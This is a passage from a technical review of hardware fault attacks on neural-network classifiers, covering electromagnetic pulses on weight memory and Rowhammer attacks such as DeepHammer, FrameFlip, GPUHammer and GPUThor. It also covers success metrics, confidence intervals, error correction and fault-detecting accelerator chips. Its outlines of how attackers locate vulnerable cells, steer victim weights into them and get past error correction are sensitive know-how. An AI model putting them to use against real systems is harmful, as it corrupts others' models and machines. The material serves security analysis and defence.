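4. A separate graphics processor (GPU), far from the coil, classifies 4,096 ImageNet pictures with this model.

The team did this for 352 chunks. They had chosen the coil position by scanning 800 points with random data in the memory. At the most sensitive point, one pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes.

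| Number format | Bits changed by one pulse, on average |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 5.97% |
| 16-bit floating point | 6.07% |
| 8-bit integer | 7.51% |
| 4-bit integer | 6.15% |

A full chunk contains about 33.6 million bits, so a pulse changed between 2 and 2.5 million of them. Most simulated attacks on weights flip only a few carefully chosen bits. The pulse overwrote whole rows of memory with the same byte, mostly in the first half of the chip, and the pattern stayed stable over repeated trials.

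All four formats had a similar number of bit errors, with slightly more in the 8-bit integers. The large differences in accuracy that followed must therefore come mainly from how the errors changed the weights.

### What a corrupted bit does to one weight

Take a weight of 0.75 in 32-bit floating point. One flip in its exponent makes it enormous, and a second turns it into something that is no longer a number:

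```
exponent bits                         value of the weight
01111110  (126)                       0.75
11111110  (254)  highest bit flips    2^127 × 1.5 ≈ 2.6 × 10^38
11111111  (255)  lowest bit flips too NaN
```

NaN ("not a number") is the format's value for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, and it is encoded as an exponent of 255 with a non-zero fraction. Any product or sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one such weight can corrupt a large part of the network's later calculations.

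An 8-bit integer has no exponent. The device multiplies the stored integer by a fixed scale factor to recover the weight. With a scale factor of 0.01, it stores 0.75 as 75, and the weight stays between −1.28 and 1.27 no matter which of the eight bits flip. Flipping the highest bit, for example, changes 0.75 to −0.53.

In one ResNet-18 chunk, the 32-bit weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and from about −3.4 × 10^38 to 3.4 × 10^38 afterwards. On average, 1.27% of the 32-bit weights in a chunk became NaN, or about 13,000 weights in a full chunk. In 16-bit floating point, the share was 0.10%, or about 2,000 weights. Breier and colleagues attribute the lower share to the shorter exponent, but this is doubtful. A weight is NaN only if its exponent bits are all ones, which is more likely by chance with five bits (1 in 32) than with eight (1 in 256). The difference more likely comes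 from which bytes the pulse wrote and where they fell within each weight.

The values the pulse wrote may also explain part of the integers' resilience. It often wrote the hexadecimal bytes FE and FF, which made up about 7.1% of the bytes in the 8-bit chunks after the fault. In two's complement, the usual format for signed integers and the one Breier and colleagues name for their weights, FF means −1 and FE means −2, although they describe FF as the largest value an 8-bit weight can have. With the scale factor above, these bytes would change a weight of 0.75 to −0.01 or −0.02. Many of the faults therefore left a weight close to zero, which a large network can often tolerate. A pulse that wrote the byte 7F, which means 127, might do more harm to the same network.

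### The first layers and the middle of the network

For the ResNets in floating point, accuracy fell to about chance level whichever chunk the team corrupted. With integers, the result depended heavily on where in the network the chunk came from:

| Model and format | Number of chunks | Accuracy without a fault | Front chunk corrupted | Middle chunk corrupted | Back chunk corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
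| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 3 | 68.77% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 6 | 72.58% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 7 | 75.24% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 4 | 74.68% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 127 | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 64 | 68.34% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
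| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 32 | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 16 | 68.16% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

With 8-bit weights, VGG-11 classified only six of 4,096 pictures (0.15%) correctly when the pulse hit the first chunk. When it hit the middle chunks, the network lost a net two correct answers and kept the accuracy of "around 70%" highlighted in the paper's abstract.

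VGG-11's layout explains the contrast. One of its fully connected layers has about 103 million weights, or 98 MB as 8-bit integers. A 4 MB chunk covers about 4% of this layer, and the pulse corrupts about 15% of the bytes in the chunk, so only 0.6% of the layer's weights change. The first convolutional layers are much smaller and fit entirely into the first chunk, and every later layer depends on the patterns they detect. This supports Kučerák and colleagues' suspicion that VGG-11's partial losses of accuracy on the Neural Compute Stick 2 were related to its large fully connected layers.

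Model size also affects the comparison. One chunk is a third of the 8-bit ResNet-18 but only a thirty-second of the 8-bit VGG-11, so the same pulse damages a much larger share of the smaller network. A 4-bit chunk also contains twice as many weights as an 8-bit one, and each corrupted byte damages two of them, which may be why the 4-bit models did worse. The collapse of the floating-point models is harder to explain by size, because corrupting one chunk of the 32-bit VGG-11, less than 1% of the network, still reduced accuracy to chance level.

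In floating-point VGG-11, accuracy was 0.05% for all the front and middle chunks, or two pictures out of 4,096. If every score is NaN, a program may return the same label for every picture and be right only on pictures of that class, which would explain the repeated figure. Such a fault would be easy to catch, because the program could check its scores for NaN and report an error. The misclassifications are silent only if the program lacks this check.

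### From the memory chip to a complete device

The pulse could not reach the GPU, so Breier and colleagues could attribute the entire loss of accuracy to the altered weights, but their experiment could not produce a device failure. On a complete circuit board, the pulse might also disturb the processor or its connection to the memory, and the device might crash before returning a label. The accuracy figures therefore apply only if the device keeps running after the pulse.

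The experiment represents an attacker who can reach a separate memory chip before or while the device starts up. This attacker doesn't need the precise timing that laser attacks on weights require. Many integrated chips protect data by spreading it over several memory blocks or using error-correcting codes. The test chip did neither, because Breier and colleagues wanted to compare the number formats without interference from these protections.

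They recommend 8-bit integers as the best compromise for small devices. This is reasonable compared with floating point, but 8-bit integers may give little protection on the smallest devices. If a whole model fits into 4 MB, its first layers share a memory with the rest of the model, and a pulse on that memory is likely to reach them. The closest case in the experiment is ResNet-18, which needed three chunks. Its accuracy fell to 7% or less in all three positions listed above.

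*Investigation of EM Fault Injection on Emerging Lightweight Neural Network Hardware*, by Goswami, Chetry and colleagues (2025), tests hardware closer to a complete device. According to Breier and colleagues' summary, the platform, built for small neural networks, stored its 8-bit weights in FRAM, a memory that keeps its contents without power. Electromagnetic pulses fired while the weights were loading reduced the accuracy of small classifiers on CIFAR-10 by up to 40%. Larger models lost less accuracy, presumably because they had more redundant weights.

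The 40% drop would take a classifier that normally scores 90% down to 50% if the figure is in percentage points, or to 54% if it is relative to the original accuracy. Both are far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the damage was milder than in most of the ResNet trials on the SRAM chip. A corrupted weight in FRAM could also survive a restart, which would clear any fault in SRAM.

### How Rowhammer reaches a chosen weight

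A Rowhammer attacker can cause faults just by running a program on the victim's machine, but has to get the victim's weights into vulnerable memory cells. Few cells flip, and each tends to flip only from 0 to 1 or only from 1 to 0.

*DeepHammer* (2020) describes an attack in three steps. The attacker first scans the memory for bits that hammering can flip. A search algorithm then looks for the smallest set of weight bits that would ruin the network, considering only bits that match a vulnerable cell. Finally, the attacker moves the memory pages containing those bits onto the vulnerable cells and hammers the surrounding rows, which has to flip the chosen bits without changing any others.

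*DeepHammer* reports an attack, tested on real systems with 11 network architectures and 4 datasets, that reduced classifiers to random guessing within a few minutes. The targets used integer weights, so no single bit flip could produce a huge value, and the attacker needed a chain of well-chosen flips. Choosing them requires full knowledge of the weights.

FrameFlip, a 2024 attack, removed this requirement by altering the program instead of the weights. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* describes how flipping a single bit in a shared code library can ruin the output of any model that uses it. Common machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow rely on this library, and the attack worked on several networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The attacker needs to know the library but not the model. A larger network or a safer number format offers little protection because the fault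 is in the code that does the arithmetic.

### GPUHammer

Both attacks targeted the main memory of ordinary computers. Large classifiers usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card.

GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds to respond, four to five times as long as a computer's main memory, which makes rapid hammering difficult. The memory also has a built-in defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before their bits flip. Lin and colleagues found that this defence could track at most 16 rows in each bank (a separately operating block of memory), so the attacker has to hammer at least 17.

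They used 24 rows and many parallel threads, and timed the accesses to fit between the memory's refresh commands. These commands come about 16,400 times in each refresh period of 23 milliseconds, after which every cell has recovered its charge. The attacker therefore has

```
24 accesses × 16,400 intervals = about 393,000 accesses per refresh period
393,000 / 24 rows              = about 16,400 accesses per row
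```

The most vulnerable cells flipped after about 12,300 accesses to a nearby row, so this was just enough. A simple single-threaded program would have managed fewer than 7,000 accesses per row with only 16 rows.

The search took about 30 hours per bank and found eight bits that flipped across the four banks tested. Each bank holds 128 MB, so the four make up about 1% of the card's 48 GB. The same method found no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. Lin and colleagues suggest that the A100's memory may be harder to disturb, have a better defence or correct single flips automatically.

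### One flip in five classifiers

The attack on a classifier assumes that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU and share its memory. The attacker first reserves a large area of memory that includes a vulnerable cell, then releases the block around that cell. RAPIDS, a popular memory manager, immediately gives released memory to the next program that requests it, so the victim's weights are stored in that block. The attacker then hammers the neighbouring rows, which it still holds.

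The team tested four of the eight flips on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two flips hit the highest bit of the exponent, and two hit the fraction. The table shows one of each:

| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the exponent | After a flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
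| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

The 16-bit format has a five-bit exponent. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.75 becomes 49,152. This bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the weights of a typical trained network, so the attacker can use almost any of them. Flipping a bit in the fraction changes a weight by less than a factor of two.

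The accuracies after the attack are the worst results from 50 attempts, each with a different, randomly chosen weight in the vulnerable cell. A single attempt would often do less damage, since multiplying a very small or unimportant weight by 65,536 may not matter much. But with the exponent flip in the table, the average loss reached 20% of the original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. All 50 attempts took about half an hour per model.

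The attack is untargeted, and the attacker does not need to know the model's weights. Unlike in the SRAM chip experiment, the weights were in the memory of the GPU that ran the classifier, so the result is better evidence about a complete system, but it holds only under specific conditions. Error correction was off, the victim used a memory manager that reuses blocks predictably, and one of the eight vulnerable cells lined up with a weight's exponent. With 32-bit weights, none of the eight did, and the attack caused little damage.

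Lin and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in January 2025. The Hacker News' *GPUHammer* (2025) reported that in July the company advised customers to switch on error correction, while noting that the risk depends on the memory device, platform and settings. On the A6000, error correction takes up 6.5% of the memory, and in Lin and colleagues' tests it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

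### The 2026 attacks and the limits of error correction

An error-correcting code stores extra check bits with each block of data. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change a correct bit or fail to detect the error. GPUHammer produced only single flips, so error correction was an effective defence against it.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used Rowhammer to corrupt page tables, which record what memory each program may use. A corrupted entry can give the attacker access to other programs' memory. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes the team as saying that they then changed one branch, a decision point in the code, in NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. A model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0%. As in FrameFlip, the attacker altered code that many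 models share. An attacker who can write to a victim's memory could in principle also make the attack targeted by replacing the weights to produce a chosen label.

The abstract of *GPUBreach* describes earlier GPU attacks as injecting "untargeted bit-flips". "Untargeted" here means that the attacker could not aim the flip at particular data, regardless of which label the classifier then returned.

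Two other attacks from April 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also corrupted page tables, and GDDRHammer could give an attacker control of the whole computer. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, Sims names the RTX 3060 as a second vulnerable card and reports that criminals are not known to have used Rowhammer.

GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack published in August 2026 by Lin, Qu, Rajeev and Saileshwar, weakened the case for relying on error correction. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it as the first Rowhammer attack to defeat error correction on NVIDIA GPUs. The attack worked on four workstation cards of the same generation, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

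GPUHammer accessed all 24 rows equally often. GPUThor accesses some rows more often than others, which makes the hammering 6.6 times as intense, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. With error correction off, GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, depending on the card, compared with GPUHammer's 16 per gigabyte (eight flips in 512 MB). With so many vulnerable cells, an attacker would find it much easier to locate one that lines up with an exponent bit, including in 32-bit weights.

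With error correction on, the A6000 usually detected the damage. CyberInsider reports that the card reset itself about once every two hours under attack. A reset ends every program on the card, so for a classifier running there it would be a device failure. Triple-bit errors could escape detection, though, and might cause a silent misclassification. The reported demonstrations concern resets and control of the host computer, so it is unclear how often an attacker could use such errors to ruin a classifier. NVIDIA says that the same access patterns caused no flips in the other two GPU memory types tested, GDDR6X and HBM2e.

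Error correction would probably also fail to repair the damage from the electromagnetic pulse on the SRAM chip, because the pulse overwrote whole rows of bytes. An alternative is to check the weights themselves, as RADAR does by storing a two-bit checksum for each group of weights and comparing it with the weights while the classifier is running. Breier and colleagues cite a detection rate of 96.1% for ResNet-18, with about 1% more computation. This kind of check doesn't depend on how the fault arose, but it would miss FrameFlip and the library attack in *GPUBreach*, which leave every weight unchanged.

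## How success is counted

Breier and colleagues use "success rate" for the share of bytes that a pulse corrupts in a memory chip, and this share reached about 15%. Bhasin and colleagues measured the share of attempts that produced a wrong label, which was 21% on the Neural Compute Stick 2. Gaine and colleagues, like most other teams, report how far accuracy falls over a set of test images. These figures measure different things, so a higher number doesn't mean a stronger attack.

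The share of corrupted bytes measures how well the pulse reaches the memory, but the figure would be different if bits were counted instead. A byte counts as corrupted if any of its eight bits changes. If the pulse overwrites a byte with an unrelated value, about half of its bits change, so 15% of the bytes corresponds to about 7.5% of the bits. That is close to the 6.0% to 7.5% that Breier and colleagues measured. Neither figure predicts the classifier's labels, since VGG-11's accuracy ranged from 0.05% to 68% at similar bit error rates.

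### Wrong labels and lost accuracy

With y for the correct label, f(x) for the normal one and f′(x) for the one under a fault, the rate of untargeted success over a set of images is

```
number of images with f(x) = y and f′(x) a label other than y
-------------------------------------------------------------
              number of images with f(x) = y
```

If the device crashes on an image, the image stays in the denominator but doesn't count as a success.

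Greco, Cena and colleagues (2025), in *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model*, apply the same rule to simulated faults in a network that detects anomalies in an electrical power system. They compute the rate both on a fixed set of correctly classified samples, shared by every model, and on the samples each model gets right itself. The choice would also matter on the Neural Compute Stick 2, where ResNet-50 normally gets 400 of the 512 test images right and VGG-11 only 363. ResNet-50's extra images are probably harder, and it may recognise them by such a narrow margin that a fault easily changes the result. Testing both models only on the images they both get right would remove this disadvantage but leave out images that matter to a user of ResNet-50.

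Most teams publish only the accuracy before and after the fault, which doesn't measure how many correct labels the fault made wrong. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten pictures correctly. A fault makes three of those eight labels wrong. Of the two labels that were already wrong, one becomes correct and the other changes to a different wrong label. Accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, a net loss of two correct labels, although the fault caused three new errors.

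| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 80% − 60% | 20 points |
| Relative fall in accuracy | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Untargeted success | 3 / 8 | 37.5% |
| Changed labels | 5 / 10 | 50% |

All four measures are in use. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (2024) reports the relative fall in accuracy and separately calls a fault "critical" if it changes the prediction. By that rule, a fault that corrects a wrong label also counts as critical.

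The fall in accuracy is smaller than the damage because it measures only the net change. Let b be the number of images that go from right to wrong, c the number that go from wrong to right, and N the total. If A₀ is the accuracy before the fault and A the accuracy after it, then

```
A₀ − A = (b − c) / N
```

Only b counts towards untargeted success, and the two accuracies alone can't separate it from c. They do set limits:

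```
b is at least    N × (A₀ − A), or 0 if that is negative
b is at most     N × A₀ or N × (1 − A), whichever is smaller
```

ResNet-50 normally classifies 400 of the 512 images correctly. If 15 are correct after a pulse, b is between 385 and 400, so the pulse succeeded on at least 96% of those 400. If 395 are correct, b could be anything from 5 to 117. The upper limit is unrealistic, because the fault would have to correct all 112 images that the model normally gets wrong. Even so, accuracy is a poor measure of a small disturbance, though it measures a collapse well.

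Research on language models shows that accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used 1,000 mathematics problems to compare two ways of storing one model's weights in 4-bit form. Accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.12% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. Singh also examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found the same pattern, with accuracy usually changing by 2% or less while 5% or more of the answers changed.

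Cancellation should be weaker for faults in ImageNet classifiers, because a wrong answer that changes at random has a one in 999 chance of becoming right when there are 1,000 labels, compared with one in three for a question with four options. But small faults don't change answers at random. On the Neural Compute Stick 2, the undisturbed ResNet-50 ranks the correct label between second and fifth for 79 of the 512 images. A slight shift in the scores could correct some of these while making some correct answers wrong, and the accuracy would barely move.

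### One table, three comparisons

Kučerák and colleagues' results on the stick show how much the denominator matters. They define the misclassification rate as the share of completed trials, each of 512 images, in which accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. Despite its name, the rate counts trials rather than individual images. The table shows their recalculated results for pulses during classification, with 256 pulses per model.

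| Model | Accuracy changed, among completed trials | Accuracy changed, among all pulses | Persistent collapse, among all pulses | Device failure, among all pulses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62 of 208 (30%) | 62 of 256 (24%) | 61 of 256 (24%) | 48 of 256 (19%) |
| ResNet-50 | 86 of 208 (41%) | 86 of 256 (34%) | 79 of 256 (31%) | 48 of 256 (19%) |
| VGG-11 | 89 of 153 (58%) | 89 of 256 (35%) | 48 of 256 (19%) | 103 of 256 (40%) |

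VGG-11 looks much more vulnerable than ResNet-50 among completed trials, but the two are almost equally vulnerable among all pulses. ResNet-50 is much more vulnerable if only persistent collapses count.

Someone deciding whether to trust the stick's answers after a pulse needs the rate among completed trials. An attacker deciding whether to fire a pulse needs the rate among all pulses. The collapse rate matters most to an operator who rarely reloads the model.

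The choice of denominator also affects whether timing appears to matter. For VGG-11, accuracy changed in 58% of completed trials when the pulse came during classification and in 60% when it came one second before. As a share of all pulses, the rate rose from 35% to 53% with the earlier pulse, because far fewer trials ended in a device failure.

The chance that a pulse makes the model mislabel a particular image is different from any of these rates. For ResNet-50, 79 of the 256 pulses were followed by a collapse, in which the model mislabeled at least 96% of the images it normally gets right. Multiplying the two rates gives a chance of about 30% that a pulse leads the model to mislabel an average image of this kind.

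**Do failures make the rate look too low?** Kučerák and colleagues warn that frequent device failures can make the rate among completed trials "misleadingly low", because the failed trials drop out of the calculation. Compared with the rate per pulse, the effect is the opposite. If R is the rate among completed trials and F is the failure rate, then

```
rate per pulse = R × (1 − F)
```

For VGG-11, the success rate per pulse is 58.2% × 0.598, or 34.8%. Leaving out trials that don't complete can only raise the success rate, sometimes by a lot. If 250 of 256 pulses crashed the device and the other six changed the accuracy, the rate would be 100% among completed trials but 2.3% per pulse.

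The warning makes more sense as a claim about what would have happened if the stick had kept running. Let u be the share of failed trials in which the accuracy would then have changed. The rate without any failures would have been

```
R × (1 − F) + u × F
```

This is higher than R only if u is higher than R. For VGG-11, it could be from 35%, if none of the 103 failed trials would have shown a change, to 75%, if all of them would have, so the measured 58% could be too low or too high. A pulse strong enough to stop the chip may well corrupt weights too, which would support the warning, but a pulse that only breaks the USB connection may leave the weights intact. It is impossible to tell from the counts which happened, and in either case a crashed stick gives an attacker no wrong labels. Kučerák and colleagues avoid most of the problem by reporting the failure and collapse rates alongside the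 misclassification rate.

Excluding the 32% of attempts that ended in a system error also raises the 2025 result from Bhasin and colleagues, from 21% to 31% (21/68). This figure is not comparable with the 41% for ResNet-50, because it counts attempts that produced a wrong label, while in 2026 a trial's accuracy counted as changed only if the number of correct answers rose or fell by at least six.

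### When one image crosses the threshold

Kučerák and colleagues treat a change in accuracy of up to one percentage point as no change. What this means depends on the number of images in the trial:

| Images per trial | Effect of one image on accuracy | Smallest net change that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56 points | 1 image |
| 128 | 0.78 points | 2 images |
| 256 | 0.39 points | 3 images |
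| 512 | 0.20 points | 6 images |

Losing one correct answer moves a trial from "unchanged" to "minor change" when the trial uses 64 images, but not when it uses 512. Two experiments with the same threshold but different numbers of images can therefore report different success rates for identical faults.

When the team varied the number of images, no trials of 64 or 128 images fell into the "unchanged" category. The team attributes this to the threshold being smaller than the effect of one image. That is true for 64 images but not for 128, where one image changes the accuracy by only 0.78 points. A strict threshold also cannot empty the category by itself, because a pulse with no effect leaves the accuracy exactly at its normal value, however few images there are. With 512 images, nearly half of the pulses during classification left ResNet-50's accuracy unchanged. Either every completed trial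 of the two smaller sizes gained or lost correct answers, or the normal accuracy was measured on different images. The team writes that it used the same images for the normal measurement and the trials, so the empty category remains unexplained.

Comparing the labels image by image would remove the need for a threshold. An intact classifier should always give the same image the same label, so even one changed label would be noticeable. Singh recommends publishing the result for each question along with the net change, and fault experiments could publish the result for each image in the same way.

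A claim that a fault left accuracy unchanged also needs enough images if it is to hold beyond the test set. Singh uses a standard formula to plan such tests. Let d be the share of images that change between right and wrong in either direction, and m the largest acceptable change in accuracy. The number of images needed is about

```
n = 6.18 × d / m²
```

The factor 6.18 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly confirming that the change is smaller than m, and an 80% chance of confirming it if the true net change is zero. If 2% of the images change and m is one percentage point, the test needs about 1,240 images. For the same m, 512 images are enough only if about four or fewer of them change.

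### How precise is 21 out of 100?

A success rate from a limited number of attempts is an estimate. The familiar way to calculate its uncertainty, for a measured rate p and n attempts, is

```
p ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n)
```

with z = 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments. This formula works badly when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1. For the three collapses from 2,750 pulses at random points on the idle stick, it gives a range from −0.01% to 0.23%, and a negative rate is impossible.

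The Wilson interval avoids this. NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives it as

```
p + z²/(2n)  ±  z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )
----------------------------------------------
                  1 + z²/n
```

For three collapses in 2,750 attempts, the interval runs from 0.04% to 0.32%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also describes this kind of interval as more reliable for small samples, if the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success.

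For 21 successes in 100 attempts, the calculation is

```
(0.2292 ± 0.0821) / 1.0384 = 0.142 to 0.300
```

The true rate could plausibly lie between about 14% and 30%. This range assumes that the 100 attempts in the 2025 experiment were independent and used equally effective settings. Neither assumption is certain, and a lasting fault could have spoiled several attempts in a row. If the results came in blocks of four identical outcomes, the 100 attempts would count as only 25 independent ones, and the range would widen to about 10–40%.

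The intervals for the 2026 experiment show that chance can't easily explain the conflicting comparisons between VGG-11 and ResNet-50:

| Measure | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy changed, among completed trials | 35–48% | 50–66% |
| Accuracy changed, among all pulses | 28–40% | 29–41% |
| Persistent collapse, among all pulses | 26–37% | 14–24% |

The two models' intervals don't overlap for completed trials or for collapses, so the models appear to differ at this setting, but in opposite directions on these two measures. For all pulses, the intervals are almost identical.

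### Why not just cut the power?

Someone who can hold a coil next to a chip can usually also unplug it, so expensive pulse equipment would have little purpose if a fault attack only stopped the classifier. Breier and colleagues similarly write that denial of service "can generally be achieved by simpler means in practice", and give cutting the power as an example.

A wrong label that nobody notices is a different kind of harm from an outage. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) list misleading a network into wrong predictions separately from making an application unavailable. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same distinction in its definition of silent data corruption.

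The difference matters because a system can react to a crash. A robot could stop moving until the classifier restarts, or a factory could send the parts to a human inspector. After a persistent collapse, nothing prompts such a reaction. At 26 images per second, the stick would return about 94,000 results an hour, and with ResNet-50 nearly all of them would be wrong.

The reply is weaker if the attack is likely to crash the device first. Consider an attacker who keeps firing pulses until the stick either collapses silently or fails visibly. If every pulse has the same chances, the collapse comes first with probability

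```
collapses / (collapses + device failures)
```

For pulses fired during classification, this is 79/127 (62%) for ResNet-50 and 48/151 (32%) for VGG-11. An attacker targeting VGG-11 would therefore be more likely to reveal the attack than to corrupt the classifier unnoticed. Firing before classification raises the proportion to 75/105 (71%).

The objection holds fully if the attacker only wants to stop the classifier, or if the wrong answers are as easy to notice as a crash. For example, a camera that reports the same label for every object will soon attract attention. The objection also holds where a system has no safe way to continue without the classifier, since a power cut may then do as much harm as wrong labels.

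An attacker with enough time and access could instead cover part of the camera lens or replace the stick's model with an altered one, and these methods can be silent too. Kučerák and colleagues removed the stick's case and usually needed to hold the coil within half a millimetre of the chip. Someone who can do that unobserved may well be able to tamper with the host computer. The pulse has an advantage mainly where the accelerator is exposed but the host is locked or checks its software. A reload also removes the evidence of a pulse, while an altered model file stays on the computer for an investigator to find.

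### A chip that reports the fault

Designers can also remove the attacker's main advantage by making the hardware detect its own errors. Maji, Lee and colleagues at MIT and Northeastern University presented such a chip in *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (2023). They tested it on a network that recognises users by their thumbprints, where an undetected error could admit the wrong person.

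The chip reads its model from external memory, where an attacker could corrupt the weights or disturb them on the way. Maji and colleagues therefore set the lowest bit of each 8-bit weight so that the weight contains an even number of ones. They then encrypt the weights in blocks of 64. When the chip reads a block, it decrypts it and counts the ones in each weight. Changing even one encrypted bit scrambles the decrypted block, and each scrambled weight then has an even number of ones only half the time. The chance that all 64 pass the check is

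```
0.5^64 = about 5 × 10^−20
```

The lowest bit contributes so little to a weight's value that accuracy hardly suffers. The chip checks incoming images in the same way.

Errors can occur during the computation even if the weights arrive intact, so the chip also uses its encryption circuit as a fault sensor for the whole chip. The circuit runs alongside the network, and an extra check compares the parity of the circuit's state with a predicted value and raises an error flag if they differ. A pulse that disturbs the network will probably disturb this circuit too.

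Maji and colleagues switched the chip's protections off to find the coil position where it was most vulnerable, then switched them on again to test them. They made 100,000 attempts each against the model, the input and the computation. The chip detected every fault, including kinds that had caused misclassifications when it was unprotected. If the attempts were independent, the Wilson interval for zero misses in 100,000 puts the true miss rate below about 0.004%. The protections add 5.9% to the chip's area and 37% to the energy for each multiplication and addition.

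When the chip detects an error, the system can reload the data or repeat the calculation, and alert the user if errors continue. Under the categories used for the Neural Compute Stick 2, a successful repeat would count as an unchanged result, and a refusal to answer would count as a device failure. An attacker who keeps firing pulses can still put the chip out of service, but the objection about cutting the power fully applies to that attack.

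Detecting computing errors depends on the pulse being broad. Maji and colleagues used a coil 4 millimetres wide, which could easily reach both the network and the encryption circuit. They did not test a laser focused on a single arithmetic unit, which might change a label without touching the sensor. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that also covers clock glitches.

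## How repeatability is tested

A success rate from one series of attempts may not hold in the next. Repeatability means that results agree when the same team repeats an experiment with the same setup and device, while reproducibility means that they agree even when the team, setup or device changes. An attacker who can practise on the victim's device needs only repeatability. Someone who finds working settings on another unit of the same product also needs reproducibility, because no two chips are exactly alike.

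### What has to recur

A fault attack can repeat in several senses, and each takes a different measurement to confirm:

| What recurs | How to check it | Which attack needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Some misclassification | Count the attempts that end in a wrong label | Untargeted |
| The same wrong label | Compare the wrong labels from different attempts | Targeted |
| The same corrupted bits | Read out the memory after each attempt and compare | Neither, but it makes both easier to plan |

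An untargeted attacker can accept a different wrong label each time, but a targeted attacker needs their chosen label to recur.

If a fault changes the same weights to the same values every time, and the device otherwise works normally, the classifier repeats the calculation and gives the same wrong label for the same image. Getting the same wrong label again doesn't prove that the fault made the same changes, because errors in many different weights can raise that label's score.

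On the Neural Compute Stick 2, some misclassification recurred but the wrong label did not. The 12 collapses that left ResNet-50 stuck on one class did not all end in the same class. Kučerák and colleagues do not report how many different classes appeared, which a targeted attacker would want to know. If all 1,000 classes were equally likely, the chance that any two of the 12 collapses shared a class would be

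```
1 − (999/1000 × 998/1000 × ... × 989/1000) = 6.4%
```

A single class that came up twice would therefore already hint that the fault favours some labels.

The class may vary because each pulse arrives at a slightly different moment in the computation. Firing pulses at the stick while it has no image to process could test this. If the class varied just as much, timing would be a less likely cause.

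The memory-chip experiment comes closer to showing that the same bits fail. Breier and colleagues fired repeatedly at one position and found the same distribution of corrupted addresses on several days and after switching the chip off and on. They call the pattern "highly deterministic" but do not say how many pulses they compared or how closely the addresses matched. The similar bit error rates they measured can't settle this, because two pulses can each corrupt 15% of the bytes without hitting the same ones. A more direct measure would be

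```
overlap = bytes corrupted by both pulses / bytes corrupted by the first pulse
```

If each pulse corrupted a random 15% of the chip, the overlap between pulses would be 15%. Most of the corruption was in the first half of the memory, and if it were random within that half, the overlap would be about 30%. An overlap near 100% would show that the same bytes fail each time. The regular rows of overwritten bytes suggest a high overlap, but without a figure it is impossible to say how high.

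The accuracy results do not show whether a second pulse on the same chunk of weights would lead to the same labels, because Breier and colleagues tested one faulty copy of the model for each chunk.

### Mapping the bits that flip reliably

A Rowhammer attacker depends on the same bits flipping again, because the attack first finds a vulnerable memory cell and then places the victim's data in it. Lin and colleagues mapped the vulnerable cells by hammering memory they had reserved themselves and recording the position and direction of each flip. Six of the eight vulnerable cells on their graphics card flipped from 0 to 1 and the other two from 1 to 0.

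They then examined what made a flip reliable by replacing rows in the hammering pattern with random ones, which showed which neighbouring rows mattered for each cell. Rows two positions away from the vulnerable row worked best, while rows one or three positions away were less reliable. For one cell, they also varied the number of hammered rows and repeated each pattern 50 times. The bit flipped consistently once the pattern had more rows than the memory's defence could track.

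The data in the surrounding cells changed how often a bit flipped, and the contents of the vulnerable row had more influence than those of the hammered rows. A flip rate measured with test data may therefore change once the row holds a model's weights.

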